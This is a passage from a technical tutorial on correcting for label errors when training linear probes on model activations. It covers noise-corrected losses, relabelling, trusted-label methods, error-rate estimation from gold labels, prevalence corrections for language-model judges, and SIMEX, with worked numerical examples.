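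These guarantees concern expected losses and can fail for a small training set in a high-dimensional space. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, some weight vector fits every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Making that vector longer brings the sigmoid loss arbitrarily close to zero and the forward-corrected loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, so both losses still need a penalty. With a strong penalty and equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives, the sigmoid loss leads to the difference of means, as logistic loss does.

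Leaving the loss uncorrected can even be useful. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, show that symmetric flips at rate ρ turn the expected loss L into

(1 − 2ρ) × (L + 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ) × R)

where R is the average loss if every label were a coin toss. R grows with the length of the weights, so the wrong labels act as a penalty, with a strength of 0.67 at 20% flips. This can give logistic regression a finite solution even when the true classes are separable. Backward correction removes the penalty, which is another reason to add a ridge penalty when using it. The benefit that Lee and Barber prove requires many more examples than dimensions. Leaving out a constant factor, the flip rate has to be at least d log n / n for n examples in d dimensions, which comes to about 28 for the 4,096-dimensional example. No flip rate can be that high.

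### Backward correction in high dimensions

*High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (El Firdoussi and Seddik, 2024) analyses backward correction when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. El Firdoussi and Seddik assume two Gaussian classes with means −μ and +μ and equal variance in every direction, label them −1 and +1, and fit ridge regression without an intercept. They then use random matrix theory to derive the distribution of the classifier's scores on new examples.

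They found that backward correction restores the average score that correct labels would give, but increases the variance. In one of their settings, 70% of examples are positive, and the labels of 30% of the positives and 40% of the negatives are flipped. There, the correction makes one term of the variance 10.7 times as large as with correct labels. That term vanishes when examples greatly outnumber dimensions, so the corrected classifier is as good as one trained on correct labels. In high dimensions, the corrected classifier can be worse than an uncorrected one.

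El Firdoussi and Seddik therefore adjust the flip rates in the correction to maximise the theoretical accuracy. The best values depend on the true flip rates and the class proportions, but not on the penalty, the number of dimensions or the distance between the classes. They tested the method on four sets of Amazon product reviews, each with 1,600 reviews and 400 features. The table shows the average accuracy over the four sets. In every case, 70% of the examples were positive and 40% of the negatives were mislabelled.

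| Positives mislabelled | Uncorrected | Backward correction | Optimised | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.1% | 74.9% | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| 40% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 56.7% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 81.7% |

The result in the last row looks too good. The optimised classifier loses only about 3 points when half of the positives and 40% of the negatives are mislabelled, even though such labels contain very little information.

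Apart from rescaling, changing the assumed flip rates only adds a constant to every label. Backward correction adds ρ1 − ρ0, which is −0.1 in the first row. The optimised method adds 1.29 in the first row, 2.29 in the second and 4.80 in the third. With 4.80 added, recorded positives have a target of 5.8 and recorded negatives a target of 3.8, so the labels have little effect on the fit, which mostly follows the average of all the activations. That average is a good direction in this model, because the origin lies halfway between the class means and 70% of the examples are on the positive side, so ignoring the labels completely would do almost as well.

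Most probes have an intercept or use activations centred on their overall mean. In either case, adding a constant to every label doesn't change the direction, so all three methods in the table would give the same direction. If the classes are equal in size, the optimised method is the same as backward correction. The large gains therefore depend on unequal classes and on where the researchers placed the origin, so they are weak evidence for using the optimised method on ordinary probes.

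### Removing or relabelling suspect examples

A researcher can also look for the wrong labels themselves. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in *Confident Learning* (2021), is a widely used way to do this. For a yes-or-no concept it works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts and score each part with a probe trained on the others, so that no example influences its own prediction.
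2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the predicted probability of the *other* class reaches that class's threshold. If both classes reach their thresholds, the more probable one counts.
4. Remove the flagged examples and retrain.

The thresholds adapt to the noise. With the usual flip rates and a prevalence of 20%, an ideal probe gives the positive class a probability of 0.80 for a clear positive and 0.05 for a clear negative. If every example is clear, the threshold is 0.65 for the positive class and 0.91 for the negative class. The method then flags recorded negatives with a positive-class probability of at least 0.65 and recorded positives with one of at most 0.09, which catches every wrong label. The method also estimates the flip rates from the numbers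 of flagged examples.

Relabelling suspect examples keeps more data than removing them. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a milder version called label refurbishment, in which the model trains on a weighted average of the recorded label and its own prediction.

Relabelling helps only when the probe is more accurate than the labels. The comparison below uses the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 500 recorded examples per class. A difference-of-means probe, trained on four fifths of the data at a time, relabels every example in the remaining fifth.

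| Distance between class means | Labels wrong before | Labels wrong after | Angle before | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 0.2% | 40° | 27° |
| 8 | 40% | 9% | 68° | 32° |
| 3 | 20% | 29% | 66° | 69° |

When the class means are 8 apart, the probe's predictions are much more accurate than its training labels, and relabelling removes most of the damage. In the first row, the angle returns to the value for clean labels. Discarding the disputed examples instead would leave 400 per class and an angle of just under 30°. A ridge penalty could not bring the angle below 40° in this example. But when the class means are only 3 apart, the probe makes more mistakes than the labeller, so relabelling makes the direction slightly worse.

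Errors that follow a cue are harder to remove, because the probe has learned the same cue. In the refund example, the labeller's mistakes turned the difference of means by 14°. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of test labels, that the complaint and refund vectors both have length 3 and the noise has variance 1. A researcher uses the turned probe to flag every review whose recorded label disagrees with its prediction. Out of 1,000 reviews, it flags 152 on average:

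| Review | Recorded label | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, no refund | Correct | 250 | 22 |
| Complaint, refund | Correct | 250 | 5 |
| Non-complaint, no refund | Correct | 250 | 15 |
| Non-complaint, refund | Correct | 150 | 30 |
| Non-complaint, refund | Wrong | 100 | 80 |

The filter removes 80 of the 100 wrong labels, but it also removes 72 correct ones. Most of those 72 are complaints that don't mention a refund or non-complaints that do. They are hard for this probe because it relies on refund mentions to detect complaints, and training on them would reduce that reliance. Without them, the direction improves only from 14° to 12°, even though the share of wrong labels falls from 10% to about 2%.

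Even a perfect filter that removed all 100 mislabelled reviews would leave an angle of 7°, because the removal makes refunds rarer among the non-complaints than among the complaints. Correcting those labels instead would bring the angle to zero. The angle is about 9° if the probe relabels the reviews it flags, and about 3° if a person checks the 152 flagged reviews and corrects the wrong labels. Confident learning usually flags fewer examples than this simple filter, so it discards fewer hard but correctly labelled examples and misses more wrong labels. Flagged examples are therefore most useful as a list of labels for a person to check.

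### Combining trusted and noisy labels

Gold loss correction uses a small set of trusted ("gold") labels together with a large noisy set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (2018). They train a classifier on the noisy labels and use its predictions on the trusted examples to estimate the error rates. For a yes-or-no concept, they estimate ρ0 as the average predicted probability of a positive recorded label over the trusted negatives, and ρ1 as one minus the same average over the trusted positives. They then train a new classifier on both sets, using forward correction for the noisy examples and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

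How much this improves the direction depends on the weight given to each set. The next comparison adds 50 trusted examples per class to the 500 noisy ones in the 4,096-dimensional example, with the class means 8 apart. It assumes logistic regression with a strong ridge penalty and known flip rates.

| Training labels | Angle, 20% flipped | Angle, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy only | 40° | 68° |
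| Trusted only | 58° | 58° |
| Both, no correction | 37° | 61° |
| Both, backward correction of the noisy labels | 38° | 67° |
| Both, forward correction of the noisy labels | 37° | 54° |

When 20% of the labels are flipped, the choice of method hardly matters. When 40% are flipped, adding the noisy labels to the trusted ones gives a worse direction than using the trusted ones alone. Forward correction avoids this by giving each noisy example 1 − 2ρ times the weight of a trusted one, which is 0.2 here. This weighting also minimises the random error. Backward correction divides by 1 − 2ρ instead, so each noisy example counts five times as much as a trusted one, and the noisy set largely determines the direction. This may be part of the reason Patrini and colleagues got better results with forward correction, although they trained whole networks and had no trusted set in that comparison.

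Gold loss correction estimates only one flip rate per class, so it can't correct a rotation. In the refund example, it would estimate ρ0 at 0.20 and ρ1 at 0. Correcting a least-squares probe for those rates still leaves its direction 14° from the right one. A researcher who suspects the cue can estimate the rates separately for reviews that mention a refund, where ρ0 is 0.40, and for the rest, where it is 0. Backward correction then replaces the label 0 with −0.67 in the refund group and leaves all other labels unchanged. The corrected labels are right on average for every kind of review, and the rotation disappears given enough data. This works only for cues the researcher has thought of, and it requires enough trusted examples in each group.

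Most of the evidence for the methods in this section comes from small tabular datasets or from whole networks trained on noisy labels. On frozen image features, Wang and Zhang recovered most of the lost accuracy just by tuning a ridge penalty, so a tuned ridge penalty is the natural baseline for any corrected loss.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, studied a related problem in language models, in which a probe trained on trusted labels produces the noisy ones. They trained linear probes on the activations for 500 pairs of responses in which a person had marked the better one. The probes then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs, which the researchers used to fine-tune the models. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, the probes agreed with the human labels only 57–62% of the time, though people agree with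 each other only about 63% of the time on that dataset.

Those labels were still useful in large numbers. In fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), 50,000 probe labels gave about the same results as 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. If the probe's errors were random, they would be equivalent to about 1,000 to 2,900 human labels under the earlier 1/κ² rule. The agreement may be partly luck, since a probe's errors are not random and fine-tuning is much more complicated than averaging activations.

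Galatolo and Beloucif also tested label smoothing, which moves the targets closer together, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25, whereas backward correction moves them further apart. They compared their smallest model fine-tuned on probe labels with the same model fine-tuned on the original human labels. Smoothing at a strength of 0.4 raised the share of comparisons that the probe-labelled model won or tied from 37% to 67%. Most of that gain came from ties, which rose from 20% to 43%, while wins rose from 17% to 25%.

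## Estimating label error rates from held-out gold labels

Most of the corrections described so far need the error rates of the recorded labels, which researchers estimate from a small held-out set of gold labels. The precision of these estimates depends on how many examples the researchers check and how they choose them.

### Choosing which labels to check

One option is to check a random sample of all the inputs. This gives the prevalence π and both flip rates, because the sample contains the two true classes in their natural proportions. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* describes this design as typical for validating disease labels in medical databases.

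The other option is to check equal numbers of recorded positives and recorded negatives. The share of errors in each group directly estimates α or β, and κ follows by subtraction. The flip rates take one more step, which uses the recorded prevalence π̃ (a simple count over the whole dataset):

π = π̃(1 − α) + (1 − π̃)β

ρ1 = (1 − π̃)β / π

ρ0 = π̃α / (1 − π)

Suppose we check 100 labels in each recorded class and find 20 errors among the positives and 5 among the negatives, so α = 0.20 and β = 0.05. If 20% of all recorded labels are positive, the formulas give π = 0.20, ρ1 = 0.20 and ρ0 = 0.05, the same rates as for the common concept in the earlier table.

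This step is easy to forget. If the flip rates are calculated directly from the checked examples, which include 85 true positives, 5 of them with a negative label, the miss rate appears to be 6% instead of 20%. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) call this problem verification bias in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*. In their example, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients as having a disease, and doctors check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients. The sensitivity (the share of true cases that the algorithm flags, or 1 − ρ1) is 94% before correction and 62% after.

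Their 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity, 55% to 68%, looks far too narrow. The estimate depends on 3 missed cases among 50 unflagged patients, and their own interval for that share is about 2% to 16%. Across the 1,000 unflagged patients, that is about 20 to 160 missed cases, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 82%.

Random sampling finds few positives when the concept is rare. Bhasin and colleagues give the example of a disease with 2% prevalence, where 500 random checks would find only about 10 true cases. If the algorithm caught 9 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 60% to nearly 100%. For the rare concept in the earlier table, with 1% prevalence, 200 random checks would include about 2 actual positives and 12 recorded positives. Checking 100 examples from each recorded class instead would estimate α at 0.86 ± 0.07.

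Checking equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives still gives a poor estimate of the miss rate, ρ1, when the concept is rare. Only about one recorded negative in 500 is a true positive here, so 100 checks of recorded negatives will usually find none. That result is compatible with any β (the share of recorded negatives that are true positives) up to about 0.04, and at that limit the labels would miss about 80% of all true positives. Measuring ρ1 requires true positives from another source, such as the factual errors that Obeso and colleagues planted to audit their hallucination labels.

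### How many checks are enough

With 20 errors in 100 checks, the 95% interval for α is about 0.13 to 0.29, and with 5 errors in 100 the interval for β is about 0.02 to 0.11. Because the two groups are independent, their variances add, and the margin for κ is

1.96 × √(α(1 − α)/n₁ + β(1 − β)/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of recorded positives and negatives checked. With 100 of each, κ = 0.75 ± 0.09. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 320 checks per class, or 640 in total. Checking more of the recorded positives, where errors are more common, reduces the total only to about 590, so equal numbers are nearly as good.

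Error rates matter most when a researcher uses them to correct something else. The earlier relation between measured and true AUC can be turned around:

true AUC = ½ + (measured AUC − ½)/κ

A measured AUC of 0.86 with κ = 0.75 gives a true AUC of 0.98. The true AUC would be 0.93 at the upper end of the interval for κ (0.84) and 1.05, which is impossible, at the lower end (0.66). If the errors are random within each class, a measured AUC of 0.86 therefore implies that κ is at least 0.72.

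We can also measure the AUC directly on the gold labels, which is more precise for a strong probe. With 85 truly positive and 115 truly negative examples, the direct estimate of an AUC of 0.98 would have a margin of about ±0.02, compared with ±0.06 for the correction. For a weak probe with a true AUC of 0.60, the direct estimate has a margin of about ±0.08, while correcting the AUC measured on 10,000 recorded labels has a margin of about ±0.02. An error in κ matters less when the AUC is close to ½, because the formula divides only the distance from ½ by κ.

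Checking equal numbers of positive and negative labels underrepresents true positives that were labeled negative. They make up a fifth of all true positives here but only 5 of the 85 in the sample. If they are unusually hard examples, each checked example in the direct estimate needs a weight to restore the original proportions, which widens the margin of error.

### Correcting a prevalence

A researcher may want to know how common a concept is, for instance what share of a model's answers contain a hallucination. The recorded share is misleading, as Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Their correction solves the formula for the recorded prevalence for the true one:

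π = (π̃ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ1 = 0.20 and ρ0 = 0.05, a recorded prevalence of 5.75% is corrected to 0.0075/0.75 = 1%. If ρ0 were 0.06, the formula would give a negative estimate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) explains that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means no true prevalence could have produced the recorded share with those flip rates. The assumed rates may be wrong or come from data too unlike the data being corrected. Sampling error can also produce such estimates when the true prevalence is close to 0 or 1.

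Their worked example shows how imprecise the correction can be for rare conditions. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate from only 32 people.

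If the checked examples are a random sample of the same data, there are more precise methods. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the recorded prevalence and adds the average difference between the gold and recorded labels. Another method estimates the share of truly positive examples in each recorded class, then averages the two shares, weighted by class size, as in the formula for π above. The comparison below shows approximate 95% margins of error for 200 random checks with a much larger set of recorded labels.

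| Method | True prevalence 20% | True prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ± 5.5 points | ± 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 4.9 | ± 4.1 |
| PPI | ± 3.9 | ± 3.1 |
| Weighted recorded classes | ± 3.7 | ± 1.3 |

For the rare concept, Rogan–Gladen and PPI are both worse than using the gold labels alone. Weighting the recorded classes reduces the variance of the gold-only estimate by a fraction κ(1 − ρ0 − ρ1), which is 56% for the common concept and 10% for the rare one.

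### Corrections for language-model judges

Researchers now apply the same statistics to language models that grade other models' answers. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that when the gold sample is random, Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also derived the estimator with the smallest possible variance. For yes-or-no labels, this estimator reduces to weighting the recorded classes. In their simulations, when the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the minimum-variance estimator.

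They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models, using 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) as gold labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96, out of a possible 1. The better methods' intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, but counting the gold votes alone gives intervals of about the same width. The judges were too weak to add much, since 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 was only 0.14 to 0.46.

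Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, given an unlimited supply of judged answers. If the judge has the same error rate for both classes, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even when half of the answers are correct. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only when between about 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

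They nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when prevalence differs between the gold set and the new data, as long as the flip rates are the same. PPI and the weighted method become biased in that case because the quantities they estimate from the gold set change with prevalence, as α did in the earlier table.

Even flip rates may not carry over from one dataset to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 was about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for two models can make the better one appear worse with high confidence, and Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology data.

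For example, suppose collection A has 20% positives and collection B has 22%, and the labels have the usual flip rates on A but miss 40% of the positives in B. The recorded prevalences are 20% and 17.1%, which wrongly suggests that B has fewer positives than A. Correcting both with A's rates gives 20% and 16.1%, which widens the false gap. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 separately for each model and reporting the difference before sharing error rates. That requires gold labels for each model, so sharing the rates saves much less labeling.

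Whichever correction a researcher uses, the interval should include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge which of 65,704 pairs taken from different reviews were similar, and estimated the model's error rates from 164 checked pairs. To include the uncertainty in those rates, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the reviewed papers and drawing new error rates from the range that the checks allowed. None of the checked pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for such pairs.

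### Testing whether errors depend on the input

A researcher can test whether errors follow a cue by comparing the wrongly and correctly labelled examples within each true class. If errors are random within a class, the two groups should differ only by chance. This comparison works with either way of choosing which examples to check.

In the refund example, checking 100 recorded complaints would find about 17 false alarms, all of which mention a refund. Only half of all true non-complaints mention one, so if the errors were random, the chance that all 17 would do so is about 1 in 130,000. So a few dozen gold labels can be enough to confirm that the errors follow a suspected cue.

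Finding an unsuspected cue from the activations is harder. In the 4,096-dimensional setting with a refund vector 8 units long, the mean activations of the false alarms and of 100 correctly labelled non-complaints differ by about 5 units along the refund vector. The random part of the difference is about 17 units long, so the measured difference points about 73° away from the refund direction. A shuffling test can still detect that the two groups differ. The researcher randomly reassigns the "right" and "wrong" marks many times and counts how often the means are at least as far apart as in the real data. In this example, the squared distance would be nearly four standard deviations above its average under shuffling. With the uneven variances used earlier, it would be only about 1.3 standard deviations above, which is easy to miss.

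Alternatively, the researcher can train a second probe to predict which labels are wrong and test it on held-out gold labels. An AUC clearly above ½ means that the errors depend on the input. In this example, a difference-of-means probe would have an AUC of about 0.78. If the refund vector were only 3 units long, the AUC would be about 0.56, which can't be distinguished from chance with only 17 errors. An AUC near ½ on a small gold set is therefore weak evidence that the errors are random.

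Studies of human labels find errors that depend on the input. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares crowdworkers' errors on CIFAR-100 with artificial errors that have the same rates for each class, and rejects the hypothesis that the two kinds of error are alike. The difference was not significant for about 50 of the 100 classes, however, so class-dependent noise may describe the errors in those classes fairly well.

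*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) plots such errors in CIFAR-10 using features from the image–text model CLIP. Some of the mislabelled images form tight groups within their true class and tend to have the label of the nearest other class. For example, one group of deer is often labelled "horse". The plot may exaggerate the clustering because it shows only wrong labels that a trained network had learned, and similar images with the same wrong label are easier to learn.

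### Estimating flip rates without gold labels

Class-dependent noise leaves a trace in the recorded labels themselves: with the usual flip rates, the probability of a positive label stays between 0.05 and 0.80, as described earlier. Menon and colleagues use these extremes to estimate the rates:

ρ0 = lowest probability

ρ1 = 1 − highest probability

The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives the prevalence. The method assumes that some inputs are certainly positive and others certainly negative. If the clearest positive has a 0.9 probability of being truly positive, its probability of being labeled positive is 0.725, and the estimate of ρ1 is 0.275 instead of 0.20.

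An ordinary logistic probe can't supply the probabilities. Its curve runs from 0 to 1 whatever the noise, so an extreme enough activation always makes the labels look perfect. Menon and colleagues used a small neural network instead. They recommend computing the minimum and maximum probabilities on examples the network did not train on, and these examples need no labels. A single odd example can distort either value, so they suggest the 1% and 99% quantiles as an alternative. This alternative fails for very rare concepts. If only 0.5% of inputs are positive, the 99% quantile falls among the negatives, so the estimated miss rate would be about 95%.

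They tested the method on public datasets with randomly flipped labels. The estimates were usually only slightly biased at low noise, but varied more as noise increased. Choosing a classification threshold requires only the difference between the two flip rates, so moderate errors in the estimates often did little harm. With 20% of positives and 40% of negatives flipped, using the estimated rates gave a classification error of 10.8% on spam emails, compared with 10.3% using the true rates. On handwritten digits, both gave 4.1%.

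These tests all used class-dependent noise. In the refund example, obvious non-complaints that don't mention a refund never get a positive label, so the lowest probability of a positive label is zero. The method would give a false-alarm rate of zero, although a fifth of all non-complaints are mislabelled. The problem is worse with a keyword rule. A flexible enough model can predict the rule's labels with near certainty, so both estimated flip rates are close to zero however bad the rule is.

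### Adding noise to remove its effect

When there is no formula for how label errors change a result, a researcher can add more errors and see what happens. Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, developed this idea into misclassification SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. It requires estimates of the flip rates and has four steps:

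1. Fit the model to the recorded labels, which already contain one dose of noise.
2. Flip more labels at random, at the same rates, to create data with two or three doses, or fractions of a dose in between.
3. Refit the model many times at each noise level and average the results.
4. Draw a curve through the averages and extend it back to zero doses.

If the labels start out correct, one round of 20% symmetric flips leaves 20% of them wrong, two rounds leave 32% wrong, and three leave 39% wrong. The least-squares weights shrink to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.216 of the length they would have with correct labels. An exponential curve through these three values gives exactly 1 at zero rounds, while a quadratic gives 0.94.

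Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, simulated logistic regression with 1,000 examples, a single yes-or-no input and 20% of the outcome labels flipped. They estimated the flip rates from 50 gold labels per class. The correct coefficient was 1. Ignoring the label errors gave 0.57 on average, SIMEX with a quadratic curve gave 0.90, and SIMEX with an exponential curve gave 0.97. The exponential version had about twice the standard error of the uncorrected estimate (0.27 compared with 0.13), but it was still a clear improvement because the uncorrected estimate was so far off. Knowing the flip rates exactly would have lowered its standard error only to 0.23.

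SIMEX does little to correct the direction of a least-squares probe. With enough data, it only restores the length of the weights, and dividing by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 does that with less work. It can't undo a rotation. In the refund example, extra random flips shrink the complaint and refund parts of the vector equally, so the extrapolated direction is still 14° off. SIMEX is more promising for single numbers with no simple correction, such as a TCAV score, though extrapolation also magnifies their sampling error.

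### Errors in the gold labels

Gold labels also contain errors. In their work on hallucination benchmarks, Chen and colleagues consider labels ideal only when many experts agree on them perfectly. They say benchmark builders should report how many annotators they used, how expert the annotators were, and how often the annotators disagreed.

The effect of errors in the gold labels depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes as the original labeller. Suppose 5% of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the recorded labels. A true α of 0.20 then appears as 0.23, and a true β of 0.05 as 0.095. The estimate of κ falls from 0.75 to 0.675, so the recorded labels look worse than they are. For a concept with 1% prevalence, randomly mislabelling even 1% of the gold examples would roughly double the apparent prevalence.

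Mistakes shared by the labeller and the checker make the recorded labels look more accurate than they are. If the same refund mentions mislead both, the checker will approve many of the false alarms, and the test for input-dependent errors will also miss the link to refund mentions. Hiding the recorded label from the checker helps keep the two judgements independent, but it doesn't help when the text misleads both. A second checker should review a random share of all the gold labels, since reviewing only the disagreements would miss shared mistakes.

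### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers can use the same gold labels to estimate error rates and to test the probe, as long as they don't train the probe on them. Deciding how many gold labels to set aside for training is harder.

By the earlier 1/κ² rule, n noisy examples per class are worth κ²n clean ones. If the researcher weights the two sets properly, gold examples simply add to that number. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 500 noisy examples per class and class means 8 apart, adding 100 gold examples per class has these effects:

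| Labels flipped | Noisy set is worth | Angle before | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 clean examples per class | 40° | 34° |
| 40% | 20 clean examples per class | 68° | 46° |

When 20% of the noisy labels are flipped, buying more of them is the cheaper way to improve the direction if a gold label costs more than about three times as much as a noisy one. When 40% are flipped, a gold label would have to cost more than 25 times as much. Neither figure applies when errors follow a cue, because such errors rotate the direction and more noisy labels can't correct that.

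A sensible start is therefore a pilot of about 50 checks per recorded class, which estimates κ to within about 0.13 in the running example and might reveal an obvious cue. Lee and colleagues suggest a smaller pilot of 10 per true class when the aim is to correct a prevalence, and use it to decide how to divide the remaining checks. Their rule sets the ratio of true negatives to true positives at approximately

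(1/π̃ − 1) × √(ρ0/ρ1)

With the usual flip rates and a recorded prevalence of 20%, this gives twice as many negatives as positives. It requires a way to find examples of each true class, which is easiest when the researcher has planted them.

Testing may require more gold labels than either of the other uses. A detector with no false positives on 100 true negatives could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 true negatives with no false positives, and more if any occur.
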